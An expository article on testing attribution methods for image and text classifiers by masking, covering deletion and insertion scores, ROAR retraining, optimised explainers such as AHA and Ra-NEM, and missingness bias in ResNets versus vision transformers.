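# Testing attribution methods by masking: deletion and insertion scores, ROAR, and the alternatives to retraining

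## How masking is used to test an attribution map

An attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a time step) mattered to that output. The scores for one input together form an attribution map, which many papers call a "saliency map" or "sensitivity map". For images, people usually draw the map as a heatmap over the picture. A common way to check an attribution map is a masking test, in which the tester overwrites the features with the highest scores, runs the model again and looks at how far the output falls.

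Suppose a neural network has been trained on labelled photographs to score every class on a fixed list. Given a photograph of a cabbage butterfly resting on a leaf, this image classifier scores "cabbage butterfly" highest. An attribution method then produces a heatmap that is bright on both the wings and the leaf. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) includes a map of this kind. The method may have given the leaf high scores by mistake, or the classifier may have learned to count a leaf as evidence for a butterfly, in which case the map is right.

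The property in dispute is faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Many papers call it fidelity, but Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that different papers use the same word for different quantities. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would have pointed to. A map that covers only the butterfly is fully plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier was using the leaf.

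### Why looking at the map is not enough

There is usually no correct answer to compare an attribution map with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers can get around this by adding a feature they know the model will use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a protocol for text classifiers in which the experimenter inserts a word that gives away the label, confirms that the trained model uses it, and then checks whether attribution methods rank it near the top. This tests the map only on the inserted word, and a classifier trained on ordinary photographs has no such known feature to check.

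Human annotations are an unreliable substitute for masking because a model may use evidence that a person wouldn't mark. If a person draws a box around the butterfly and the tester computes how much of the map falls inside, a map that highlights the leaf scores badly even if the model relied on the leaf. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a simpler example. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks strokes on the left, so blank paper there can be strong evidence for "3". A heatmap that colours in only the digit misses this evidence.

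A map can look sensible without being trustworthy. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that several methods' maps looked strikingly like the output of a plain edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data. They also replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, step by step from the top layer down, and recomputed the maps for a photograph of a bird. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave essentially the same map throughout. With integrated gradients (described below), the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signed ranking of the pixels had lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. Someone judging these maps by eye would have accepted them as explanations even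 after randomization had destroyed what the network had learned.

An attribution map can also look bad and still be accurate. Raw gradient maps tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to reduce the speckle, but conceded that it might accurately reflect what the network does. They had no ground truth, so they compared methods by visual coherence on a random sample of 200 images.

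### The shared procedure

Masking tests replace the human judge with the model's own output. Samek and colleagues set out a general version for colour images in 2015, and later tests mostly follow the same steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores in the attribution map. A feature can be a single pixel or a small patch.
2. Choose a removal fraction, the share of features to mask at this step. Many papers call it the threshold or drop rate.
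3. Overwrite those features with a replacement value, such as black, the average colour of the dataset, or noise. Many papers call this the baseline.
4. Run the model on the masked input and record its output.
5. Raise the removal fraction and repeat, which gives a curve of output against the share removed.
6. Do it all again with a random control, a ranking made without looking at the model.

In their experiments, Samek and colleagues cut each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. They filled the patches with random pixel values, starting with the highest-scoring patch and stopping after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times to even out the randomness and used 5,040 images per dataset.

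A masking test needs a control in which patches are removed in random order. Damage anywhere in an image tends to lower the score, so a falling curve is evidence for a map only if it falls faster than the curve for random removal. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, gradient maps failed this test because removing patches in the order they gave lowered the score less than removing them in random order. Hooker and colleagues added a fixed edge filter as a further control, which is sensible because some attribution maps closely resemble edge drawings.

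### Four choices that separate the tests

Tests that follow these steps can still disagree, because the steps leave many choices open. One choice is the removal order. Most-relevant-first (MoRF) masks the highest-scoring features first, so a faithful map should make the output drop sharply early on. Least-relevant-first (LeRF) masks the lowest-scoring features first, so a faithful map should keep the output high for as long as possible. A tester can also start from an emptied input and add the top-ranked features first. Deletion and insertion scores are the areas under the output curves for removing and adding features, respectively.

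Deleting the top-ranked features and keeping only those features are different tests, and they can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite order. Suppose a classifier adds 0.5 to the butterfly score if at least one wing is visible and another 0.3 if there is a leaf, so the full photograph scores 0.8. One map ranks the left wing first and another ranks the leaf first. Masking the left wing leaves the score at 0.8, because the right wing is still visible, while masking the leaf lowers it to 0.5, so the leaf map does better on deletion. But the left wing alone scores 0.5 and the leaf alone 0.3, so the wing map does better when only the top feature is kept. The tests disagree because of redundancy, meaning that several features carry the same information. Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are a general problem.

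The tester also has to choose a replacement value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) sort the usual ones for images into noise; single values, such as zero or the mean; local replacements, which average or shuffle the surrounding region; and spectral replacements, which preserve part of the image's frequency content. For text, the tester can replace a word with a [MASK] token or delete it. A good replacement should remove the information without making the image bizarre, but these two aims conflict.

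The tester must also decide whether to retrain the model. Testing without retraining takes much less computation, though two configurations of the test still took Samek and colleagues roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. Retraining means a complete training run for each removal fraction, and usually several, because training the same network twice never gives quite the same result. The best-known test that retrains the model is ROAR (Remove and Retrain), from Hooker and colleagues.

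The tester can measure either the model's score for one prediction or its accuracy over a dataset. The class score responds to small changes and needs no labels, because the tester can track the class the model predicted before masking. Accuracy can change only when the top class changes. If masking lowers the score for "cabbage butterfly" from 0.9 to 0.6 and it remains the top class, accuracy stays the same. Accuracy is also calculated over many images, so a good result does not show that the map for any particular image is good.

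### The attribution methods under test

A small group of methods recurs in the experiments. Write $S_c(x)$ for the classifier's score for class $c$ on input $x$.

The input gradient, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, measures how much the score would change if pixel $i$ changed very slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked pixels by the size of this gradient, which takes a single backward pass to compute. The gradient can understate a feature's importance when the output saturates. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The gradient there is about 0.034, which makes the feature look almost irrelevant, even though moving it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993.

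Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, gets around this by starting at a reference input $x'$, often a black image, and adding up the gradients on the straight line from there to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$, so the feature in the example above gets the full 0.993.

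SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. It averages because gradients can differ sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the noisy copies. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) gives VarGrad as the mean of the squared gradients minus the square of the mean gradient, so VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared return nearly the same map where the mean gradient is near zero.

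Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of responses for each learned visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is a smooth blob without pixel-level detail.

Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how far the score falls at each position, so it needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for convolutional networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Because occlusion is a form of masking, a masking test checks it with much the same operation that produced its scores, which may favor it over other methods.

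### Strange inputs or a different model

A butterfly photograph with a third of its area blacked out is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the images in an ordinary training set. We may therefore learn little about the remaining pixels from the model's output. If the butterfly score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the black squares may have covered the evidence, or their hard edges may have lowered the score because the classifier wasn't trained on images like this.

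Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to masking tests in 2017. They reported that they could not think of an empirical evaluation that would separate the artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they derived a method from axioms instead. The random control only partly answers the objection. It masks the same number of pixels but scatters them across the picture, while an attribution map may concentrate them in one solid patch, and the two masked pictures may not be equally unlike the images the network was trained on.

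Retraining addresses the problem that masked images are unfamiliar to the classifier. If the tester masks the training images as well and trains a new model on them, masked images become normal for that model, and its accuracy shows how much usable information is left in them. But the new model may rely on different features from the original. Suppose the original classifier recognised butterflies by their wings alone, and a perfectly faithful map ranked the wings first. If the tester masks the wings in every image and retrains, the new classifier may learn to use antennae and leaves instead. Its accuracy would then barely fall, and the map would score badly despite being right about the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the one that produced the map, but they argue that a clear fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed features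 were informative to the original. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness tests, which covers only tests that hold the model fixed.

If the model isn't retrained, its output may fall because the masked input is unusual rather than because of what the mask removed. Retraining addresses this problem, but the measurement then applies to a different model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask token. Its scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within a set tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. Blacking out patches therefore does not qualify for a classifier trained only on whole photographs. It is reasonable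 to require that new models be trained on masked inputs from the start, but this does not help with models that are already trained.

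## Deletion and insertion scores: testing without retraining

Deletion and insertion scores take little compute because the tester uses the trained model as it is. In the deletion test, the tester overwrites the top-ranked features first, and a low score is good because it means the model's output dropped sharply early on. In the insertion test, the tester restores those features first, so a high score is good because it means the output recovered early.

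### Calculating the scores and counting the model calls

Suppose the tester removes or restores the features in $n$ equal steps. Write $D_k$ for the model's output after $k$ steps of deletion and $I_k$ for its output after $k$ steps of insertion. The output is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted for the intact input. The trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points on a curve with straight lines, gives the areas:

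$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{D_{k-1}+D_k}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{I_{k-1}+I_k}{2}$$

Some papers take a plain average of the outputs instead, which makes little difference with a hundred steps but a noticeable difference with four. The tester computes both scores for each image and averages each score over many images.

Each curve takes $n+1$ runs of the model. The two curves share the run on the intact input, so computing both scores takes $2n+1$ runs, or $2n$ if they use the same replacement value and so also share the run on the emptied input. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time would take 50,177 runs for a single curve. Removing 1% at a time takes 201 runs for both scores, and neither score requires gradients or training.

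Making the map often takes more computation than testing it. RISE, an attribution method described below, runs the model 8,000 times per photograph to explain ResNet50, a widely used convolutional image classifier. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) puts the number of runs needed to build a ranking in the thousands, excluding the runs needed to score it.

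A tester can also estimate the area under the curve from randomly chosen points. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the average over these points equals the full area in expectation, and they bound the error. For an output between 0 and 1, this bound implies that 185 random points are enough to come within 0.1 of the full area at least 95% of the time, however many pixels the image has.

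### From pixel flipping to RISE

The deletion score grew out of pixel flipping. Samek and colleagues credit Bach and colleagues with the original version, for images with only two pixel values, in which the tester flips one pixel after another. Their own 2015 test extended it to patches of colour images, and they reported the area over the curve, so a higher number was better:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(S_c(x) - S_c(x^{(k)})\right)$$

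Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after the tester overwrites the $k$ highest-ranked patches, and $L$ is the total number of patches removed. The formula gives the original output minus the average height of the curve, so for a fixed model and set of images it ranks maps in the same order as the area under that curve would. But Samek and colleagues masked only a small part of each image, so they compared only the top of each ranking. A full deletion score also depends on how a map orders the rest of the image.

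*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores under those names, along with an attribution method also called RISE. The method masks a photograph in thousands of random ways. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid of cells that are on or off with equal probability. The method then enlarges the grid, softens the edges of the cells, and shifts the result by a random amount. A pixel's importance is the average class score over the masks that leave it visible.

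They used a different replacement for each score. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because restoring pixels on a plain canvas creates sharp outlines that can mislead the classifier. For example, it may label an oval patch on a grey background "balloon". For deletion, they used a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so its output would hardly fall. These reasons are sensible, but both scores still depend on the replacement value, and the constant fill still produces out-of-distribution inputs.

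With ResNet50 classifying labelled photographs from ImageNet, RISE had the best deletion score, 0.108, and the best insertion score, 0.727. Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677, and occlusion scored 0.142 and 0.662. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, scored 0.122 and 0.694. RISE and occlusion may benefit from building their maps by masking, since the tests also use masking.

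For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two similar quantities. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation picks out of a text $x$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = S_c(x) - S_c(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = S_c(x) - S_c(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when the tester removes the chosen words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those words, so lower is better, despite the name. For attribution maps, the tester averages each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

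Their results on film reviews show why these scores are useful alongside human judgement. They compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weigh words against each other. Attention weights agreed more closely with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417 on a measure of agreement against 0.280 for LIME. But LIME was more faithful as measured by comprehensiveness, scoring 0.187 against 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random rankings.

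Whether a higher or lower score is better also depends on what the tester measures. *DEX-AR* (2026) tracks perplexity, which rises as a language model assigns the text a lower probability, so a larger area under the deletion curve is better.

### Where deletion and insertion disagree

Suppose a model has four input features and outputs 0.9 when feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and 0.1 otherwise. Features 3 and 4 have no effect. One attribution map correctly ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4. Another ranks them 1, 3, 4, 2, which puts feature 2 last even though it matters as much as feature 1.

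The tester removes one feature at a time, in steps of 25%. Under the correct ranking, the output goes 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, because feature 2 keeps it at 0.9 after feature 1 is removed. The four strips under this curve have areas of 0.225, 0.125, 0.025 and 0.025, which add up to a deletion score of 0.40. Under the wrong ranking, the output stays at 0.9 until the last step, and the score is 0.80.

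The insertion test gives both maps the same score, 0.80. With either map, it restores feature 1 first, which immediately raises the output to 0.9, and restoring the remaining features doesn't change the output.

Now suppose the model outputs 0.9 only when features 1 and 2 are both present. Deletion no longer separates the maps, because removing feature 1 alone lowers the output to 0.1. Insertion does, because the output recovers only once both features are back.

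| Model | Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OR 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 OR 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 OR 2 | average of all 24 rankings | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 AND 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 AND 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 AND 2 | average of all 24 rankings | 0.33 | 0.33 |

So insertion can miss a wrongly ranked feature when features can substitute for each other, and deletion can miss one when the model needs them together. Compared with the averages, which serve as the random control, the wrong ranking does better than chance on one score and worse on the other. A deletion score also means little by itself, because 0.33 is no better than chance for the AND model, while no ranking can score that low for the OR model.

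The disagreement comes from interactions between features. Picard and colleagues proved that for a linear model, in which each feature adds its own fixed contribution, the attribution methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion.

The two scores can disagree badly on image classifiers, which are far from linear. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) scored eleven methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score, 0.065, and the worst insertion score, 0.154. Grad-CAM scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion. A likely reason is that integrated gradients scatters its top pixels across the picture. Blacking out scattered pixels quickly spoils the whole image, but restoring them doesn't bring back a recognisable object.

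Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, saw a similar split in models that label every pixel of an image. A method based on masking regions did best on deletion, while a relative of Grad-CAM that produces broad, smooth maps did best on insertion. They concluded that insertion tends to favour broad maps and chose not to rank methods by insertion alone.

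A common remedy is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. This works well in the four-feature example, where the correct ranking gets 0.40 and the wrong one gets 0 under both models. With real classifiers, the difference mostly reflects the insertion score. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison on ResNet50, the eleven insertion scores span 0.41 and the deletion scores only 0.08, so integrated gradients ranks last despite having the best deletion score.

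### Searching for the best possible insertion curve

If a high insertion score meant that a map was faithful, the highest-scoring map would be the best one. Zhang and McMillan searched for such a map to find out what kind of map scores well. For each of five removal fractions, from 90% down to 10%, they used 100 gradient steps to look for a mask that keeps the required share of the photograph and makes the class score as high as possible. Each smaller mask must lie inside the next larger one. They averaged the five masks to get a single ranking of the pixels, then scored that ranking with the ordinary insertion test.

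The search found maps with higher insertion scores than any of the eleven existing methods. On ResNet50 the optimised maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, they scored 0.729, compared with 0.487. But the maps were speckled and fragmented. In a sample of 100 photographs with VGG16, the largest connected patch held on average only 2.4% of the top-ranked fifth of the pixels.

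The deletion score on ResNet50 was 0.207, worse than for any existing method, which was some warning. Subtracting it from the insertion score hides this, because the difference of 0.64 is still far above the 0.42 for Grad-CAM.

Zhang and McMillan then looked at the hidden layers. A convolutional network such as ResNet50 has a last block of 2,048 channels, each of which responds to some learned visual pattern. For every photograph they switched off the channels that supported the original prediction, always taking next the one whose loss hurt most, until the class probability had fallen to half. If the classifier gave "cabbage butterfly" a probability of 0.8, they would stop at 0.4. With those channels still off, they ran the insertion test again and calculated the share of the score that survived:

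$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the supporting channels off}}{\text{insertion score with all channels on}}$$

For the existing methods in this comparison, $\rho$ on ResNet50 was between 0.38 and 0.46, so switching off the channels removed more than half of the score. For the optimised maps, $\rho$ was 0.82. As a control on VGG16, Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of channels at random, which left the scores almost unchanged for every method. The optimised maps raised the class score largely without the channels that mattered most for the original photograph. They call this pathway rerouting.

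In another check, they started from an entirely black canvas and used the procedure to try to make the network predict each of the 999 classes it did not already predict. This worked for 97.1% of the classes on ResNet50 and 94.7% on VGG16, even though a black canvas holds no evidence for any class. The replacement value was not black, however, so a mask that blends the two can draw a pattern, which the network then classifies.

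The black-canvas result concerns the blended masks used during the search, but the insertion test uses only the final ranking and masks each pixel fully or not at all. The value of $\rho$ does concern the ranking, but a high value could also arise if a map amplified other channels that were active on the original photograph and merely ranked lower. Zhang and McMillan also compared hidden activations directly. The optimised maps moved them furthest from their original values, though integrated gradients changed their direction more. They acknowledge that every insertion step changes the hidden layers somewhat. Because $\rho$ has no threshold at which a map becomes wrong, as they also acknowledge, it can rank methods but can't certify one.

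Their remedy, ClipGrad, filters the search. In its strictest form, it cancels any part of a gradient step that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the original photograph. On ResNet50, this reduced the insertion score from 0.849 to 0.590, $\rho$ from 0.82 to 0.42, and the success rate on the black canvas from 97.1% to 0.1%. So about 0.26 of the original insertion score depended on moves that the filter blocks. The remaining score still beat those of all eleven existing methods, which suggests that optimising the curve can find useful rankings if the search is constrained.

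### Training networks to produce high-scoring maps

Two papers from 2026 train a separate network, an explainer, to produce maps with good scores in a single pass. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trained its explainer to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area, with equal weight on each. The classifier was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

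Training on these areas is difficult because computing them requires sorting the features. A small change to a map usually leaves the order unchanged but sometimes swaps two features abruptly, so there is no useful gradient. Schinagl and colleagues replace the sort with a soft version in which a region can belong partly to several ranks. The scores then change smoothly with the map, which makes ordinary training possible.

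They knew that an explainer could exploit the test. They write that optimising at the pixel level would let it pick up fine-grained artefacts that exploit the particular classifier's weaknesses. So they average the map over the cells of a grid before ranking, randomly change the grid's size and position during training, and penalise isolated peaks.

The table gives some of their results for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. AHA is their explainer. TIS removes subsets of the transformer's patches and records the effect. MDA searches for the best-scoring order of patches for each image. The average drop is the percentage by which the class score falls when the tester dims each pixel according to the map, so lower is better.

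| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 11.2 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 48.7 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra training steps on each image | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 12.5 | 0.547 |

With the extra steps, AHA has the best deletion and insertion scores. TIS, which doesn't optimise any of these measures, still does better on the average drop, which AHA's training did not target. On a second transformer with larger patches, the refined AHA has the best average drop and deletion score, but its insertion score is slightly below that of TIS (0.6080 against 0.6094).

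AHA's maps closely follow the outlines of objects. This is weak evidence of what the classifier relies on, although Schinagl and colleagues count it as a strength. The explainer processes the photograph with DINOv3, a separate vision network, so the outlines may come from that network rather than the classifier. The penalty on isolated peaks also discourages scattered maps, even if the classifier relies on scattered pixels.

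Møller and colleagues attach their explainer, Ra-NEM, to the classifier's internal layers. During training they draw a random number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, and replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise. They reward the explainer if the classifier still gives a high probability to its original class. They trained it on 10,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 others with four classifiers. The average difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 for RISE.

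On VGG16, Ra-NEM came only fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because it predicts a map without testing anything on the image, and so sometimes highlights the wrong area.

As written, their training loss only keeps the top-ranked pixels, whereas the deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues removes them. The derivation of the loss treats keeping and removing as equivalent, with areas under the two curves that add up to 1, but this holds only because its formula for the deletion curve also keeps the top-ranked pixels at each step. In the four-feature OR model, both rankings have an insertion score of 0.80, so a loss of this kind would be the same for both, although their deletion scores are 0.40 and 0.80.

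### Whether an optimised score is still evidence

Researchers already judge attribution methods by these areas, so Møller and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts the areas as a measure of quality should be willing to maximise them directly instead of using a heuristic and hoping it scores well. Schinagl and colleagues add that earlier explainers often learned by imitating another attribution method and could pick up its biases, whereas theirs learns from the classifier's responses to masking. Both groups also vary the conditions during training so that the explainer can't adapt to a single version of the test.

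Møller and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. If the best set of $n$ features always lies inside the best set of $n+1$, then the ranking with the largest insertion area also gives the best set of every size. They call this condition monotonicity and accept that it is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

This assumption can easily fail. Suppose a model with four features outputs 0.9 when features 1 and 2 are both present, 0.3 when feature 3 is present without the full pair, and 0.1 otherwise. The best single feature is 3, but the best pair is 1 and 2, so no ranking is right for both sizes. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 has an insertion area of 0.60 and the order 3, 1, 2, 4 has 0.50, so maximising the area would put the most informative single feature third. Møller and colleagues reply that any method that returns a single map makes the same assumption. This is fair, but it only shows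 a limit on what rankings can express and gives no reason to trust the ranking with the largest area.

Once a method has been trained on a score, a good score mostly shows that the training worked, so evidence that the map is faithful has to come from other tests. Schinagl and colleagues concede that the two areas are proxies with known shortcomings, and they report further tests, including other masking tests. Møller and colleagues measured how much of an image the tester must set to zero, in the order given by the map, before ResNet50 changes its prediction. The share was 16.8% with Ra-NEM and 24.2% with RISE. This favors Ra-NEM, but the measure is similar to the deletion score, so a map that exploits zeroed pixels could do well on both.

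Ra-NEM also passed a randomization check like the one by Adebayo and colleagues, since its maps changed almost completely when the classifier's weights changed. This shows that Ra-NEM doesn't just outline whatever object is in the picture, but it doesn't rule out rerouting, because a pixel pattern that exploits one particular network also depends on that network's weights.

Zhang and McMillan recommend reporting insertion together with a check such as $\rho$ or the black canvas before calling a high-scoring map faithful. Adding such a check would be sensible for AHA and Ra-NEM, but the available checks are weaker for transformers than for convolutional networks. For a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan replaced the channels in $\rho$ with image patches. Their unfiltered optimised maps then scored 0.453, slightly better than two established methods at 0.462 and 0.467, even though the same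 search had produced the requested class from a black canvas 99.5% of the time.

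## Blacked-out patches: how a ResNet and a vision transformer respond

Deletion and insertion scores rely on the assumption that overwriting a patch removes its information and does nothing else. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that this assumption failed badly for a convolutional network, because black patches pushed its predictions towards a few classes unrelated to the pixels still visible. They call this distortion missingness bias. It was much weaker in a vision transformer, which lets the tester leave patches out instead of painting over them.

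### Why black is not neutral

A convolutional network slides small filters over a grid of pixel values. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and sums the results, so every cell of the grid must hold a number. To mask part of an image, the tester therefore has to replace its pixels with other values.

Masked pixels are usually set to zero, which is meant to stop them adding anything to the network's weighted sums. But most networks also add constants at each layer, and a block of zeros beside ordinary pixels creates a sharp edge, which many filters detect. The colour that zero represents also varies, because image pipelines commonly subtract the training set's mean colour before the image reaches the network. A zero written before this step is black, while a zero written after it is the mean colour, a dull grey. Mean-colour replacement is still used for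 vision transformers, for example in the deletion test of *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026).

The network may treat the colour of a mask as evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered the main object in ImageNet photographs and recorded what ResNet-50 predicted. With a black cover, it often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse. It also mistook the bee eater, another bird, for a kite or a vulture. Accuracy on these classes therefore fell by more than the loss of the bird would explain. The opposite can happen with sunglasses because they are often black, so a black cover removes less evidence than the tester intended.

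Picard and colleagues found that a ResNet50V2 makes confident predictions on some replacement images alone. Realistic filling isn't always neutral either. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) rules it out for detectors of AI-generated images, because the generative model that does the filling leaves the same traces used for detection.

### Removing patches from ImageNet photographs

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with ViT-S, a vision transformer (22 million). They trained both on ImageNet with only random crops and flips as augmentation, and tested them on 10,000 validation photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. To remove a patch from the ResNet's input, they painted it black.

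The transformer was tested with token dropping. A vision transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Its attention layers then combine the tokens through weighted averages, which work for any number of tokens. The tester can therefore delete some tokens after adding the position codes, without putting any replacement values in their place, and the remaining tokens still carry their original positions.

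Patches were removed in three orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. For both models, the two salience orders came from a ResNet-50 saliency map, so they were only a rough guide to which patches the transformer used.

With half the patches removed at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. The transformer's predictions remained spread almost evenly over the classes. In one example, the ResNet labelled a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The transformer predicted "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

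The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Jain and colleagues measured how closely the new labels were related to the old ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to its original ones, while the transformer's were usually still related.

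The saliency map may have ranked some important patches too low, which would explain part of the early flipping but not the crossword predictions. Losing evidence for a flatworm should make the model less certain, but it shouldn't make the model predict a crossword.

Missingness bias can make a good ranking fail to beat a random one. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed patches from ImageNet photographs and calculated the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, where a lower area means a greater loss of accuracy. They compared black and grey patches with their own method, layer masking, which is designed to run the network on only the visible region.

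| How they removed the patches | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey (ImageNet mean) | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey patches, random removal did more damage than removing the most salient patches first. By the usual rule, a tester would conclude that the saliency ranking was worse than chance. Layer masking reverses the result. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the damage from random removal to the crossword pattern that randomly chosen squares form, whereas salient patches tend to lie together in one block. Results for irregular segments that follow the image's contents support this explanation. With black segments, the area under the curve was 0.395 for random order and 0.124 for most salient first, so the ranking did much better than chance.

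### Four explanations, one of them random

Jain and colleagues used LIME to see how the bias affects a comparison of attribution maps. They fitted LIME's linear model to the class scores for 1,000 copies of each image with random patches removed, and took each patch's weight as its importance.

They then ran a top-k removal test, which removes the $k$ highest-ranked patches and counts how many images keep their original prediction. For each classifier, they tested four rankings:

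- LIME applied to that classifier
- LIME applied to a second network with the same architecture but a different random start
- LIME applied to the other architecture
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four rankings changed the predictions at roughly the same rate, so the test didn't distinguish the classifier's own explanation from a random one. The transformer's own explanation changed its predictions fastest, followed by its twin's. The ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect on the transformer, as one would hope.

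The tie on the ResNet has two possible causes. The test may be too distorted to distinguish good maps from bad ones, or LIME may have produced bad maps, since it also depends on predictions for blacked-out images. Jain and colleagues found evidence that the maps were bad. They ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The overlap was barely greater than between random rankings. But the test is clearly distorted too, because even removing patches at random changed the ResNet's predictions very quickly.

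### Retraining, token dropping and the choice of architecture

Jain and colleagues retrained both models with half of the patches, chosen at random, missing from the training images. This is simpler than ROAR, which uses the attribution map to choose what to remove. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions until many more patches had been removed, and its own LIME explanation now beat the other three. The transformer behaved much as before. Jain and colleagues concluded that a fair test requires retraining for convolutional networks but not for vision transformers with token dropping.

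ResNet-18, VGG-16, Inception v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks all showed the same bias. It also appeared when the patches were filled with the mean colour, random colours or noise, though it was weaker with very large patches. Blurring reduced it too, but a person could still roughly recognise many of the fully blurred photographs, so blurring left some of the information in place.

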